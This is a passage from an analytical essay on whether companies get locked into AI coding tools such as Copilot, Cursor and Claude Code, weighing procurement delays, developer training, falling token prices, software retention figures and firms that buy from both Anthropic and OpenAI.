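The best evidence that companies switch slowly comes from those that were stuck with Copilot. A European software company with 150 engineers bought it in the summer of 2025, probably because it was already a Microsoft customer. The company had budgeted only for $19 subscriptions, and legal and IT questions kept it from approving any other tool for six months. Its developers' default model in Copilot was ten months old, and many did not know whether they could change it. At another company Orosz describes, moving from Copilot to Cursor "took forever". If such delays protected Copilot when engineers preferred its rivals,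 they could protect Claude Code later.

But the delays did not fully determine which tools developers used. A senior engineer at the European company was sure that some colleagues were paying for unapproved tools themselves. Training is also a weaker barrier than it sounds, because much of what developers learn applies to any agent. The experienced developers that Huang and colleagues observed gave agents clear context, planned the design and checked the results, all of which they could do with another product.

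Long contracts would be a stronger barrier, and Anthropic is offering discounts to get them. But customers have good reason to hesitate, because prices are falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 to $0.68. A company that agreed to a fixed price in March could soon have been paying much more than its competitors.

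Ordinary business software companies also have contracts and trained users, which can discourage switching. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that net revenue retention at 25 public software companies fell from 125% in 2022 to 112% in 2025. This is only mild evidence against lasting lock-in, because a weaker economy may explain some of the decline, and 112% means existing customers were still increasing their spending overall.

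A company that already pays both Anthropic and OpenAI has usually completed much of the security and purchasing work for each, so it can move tasks between them without starting again. By April, about half of the businesses on Ramp that used either supplier paid both. Slow approvals may therefore do little to protect Anthropic from OpenAI, but they may make it much harder for a third company to reach the customers they share.
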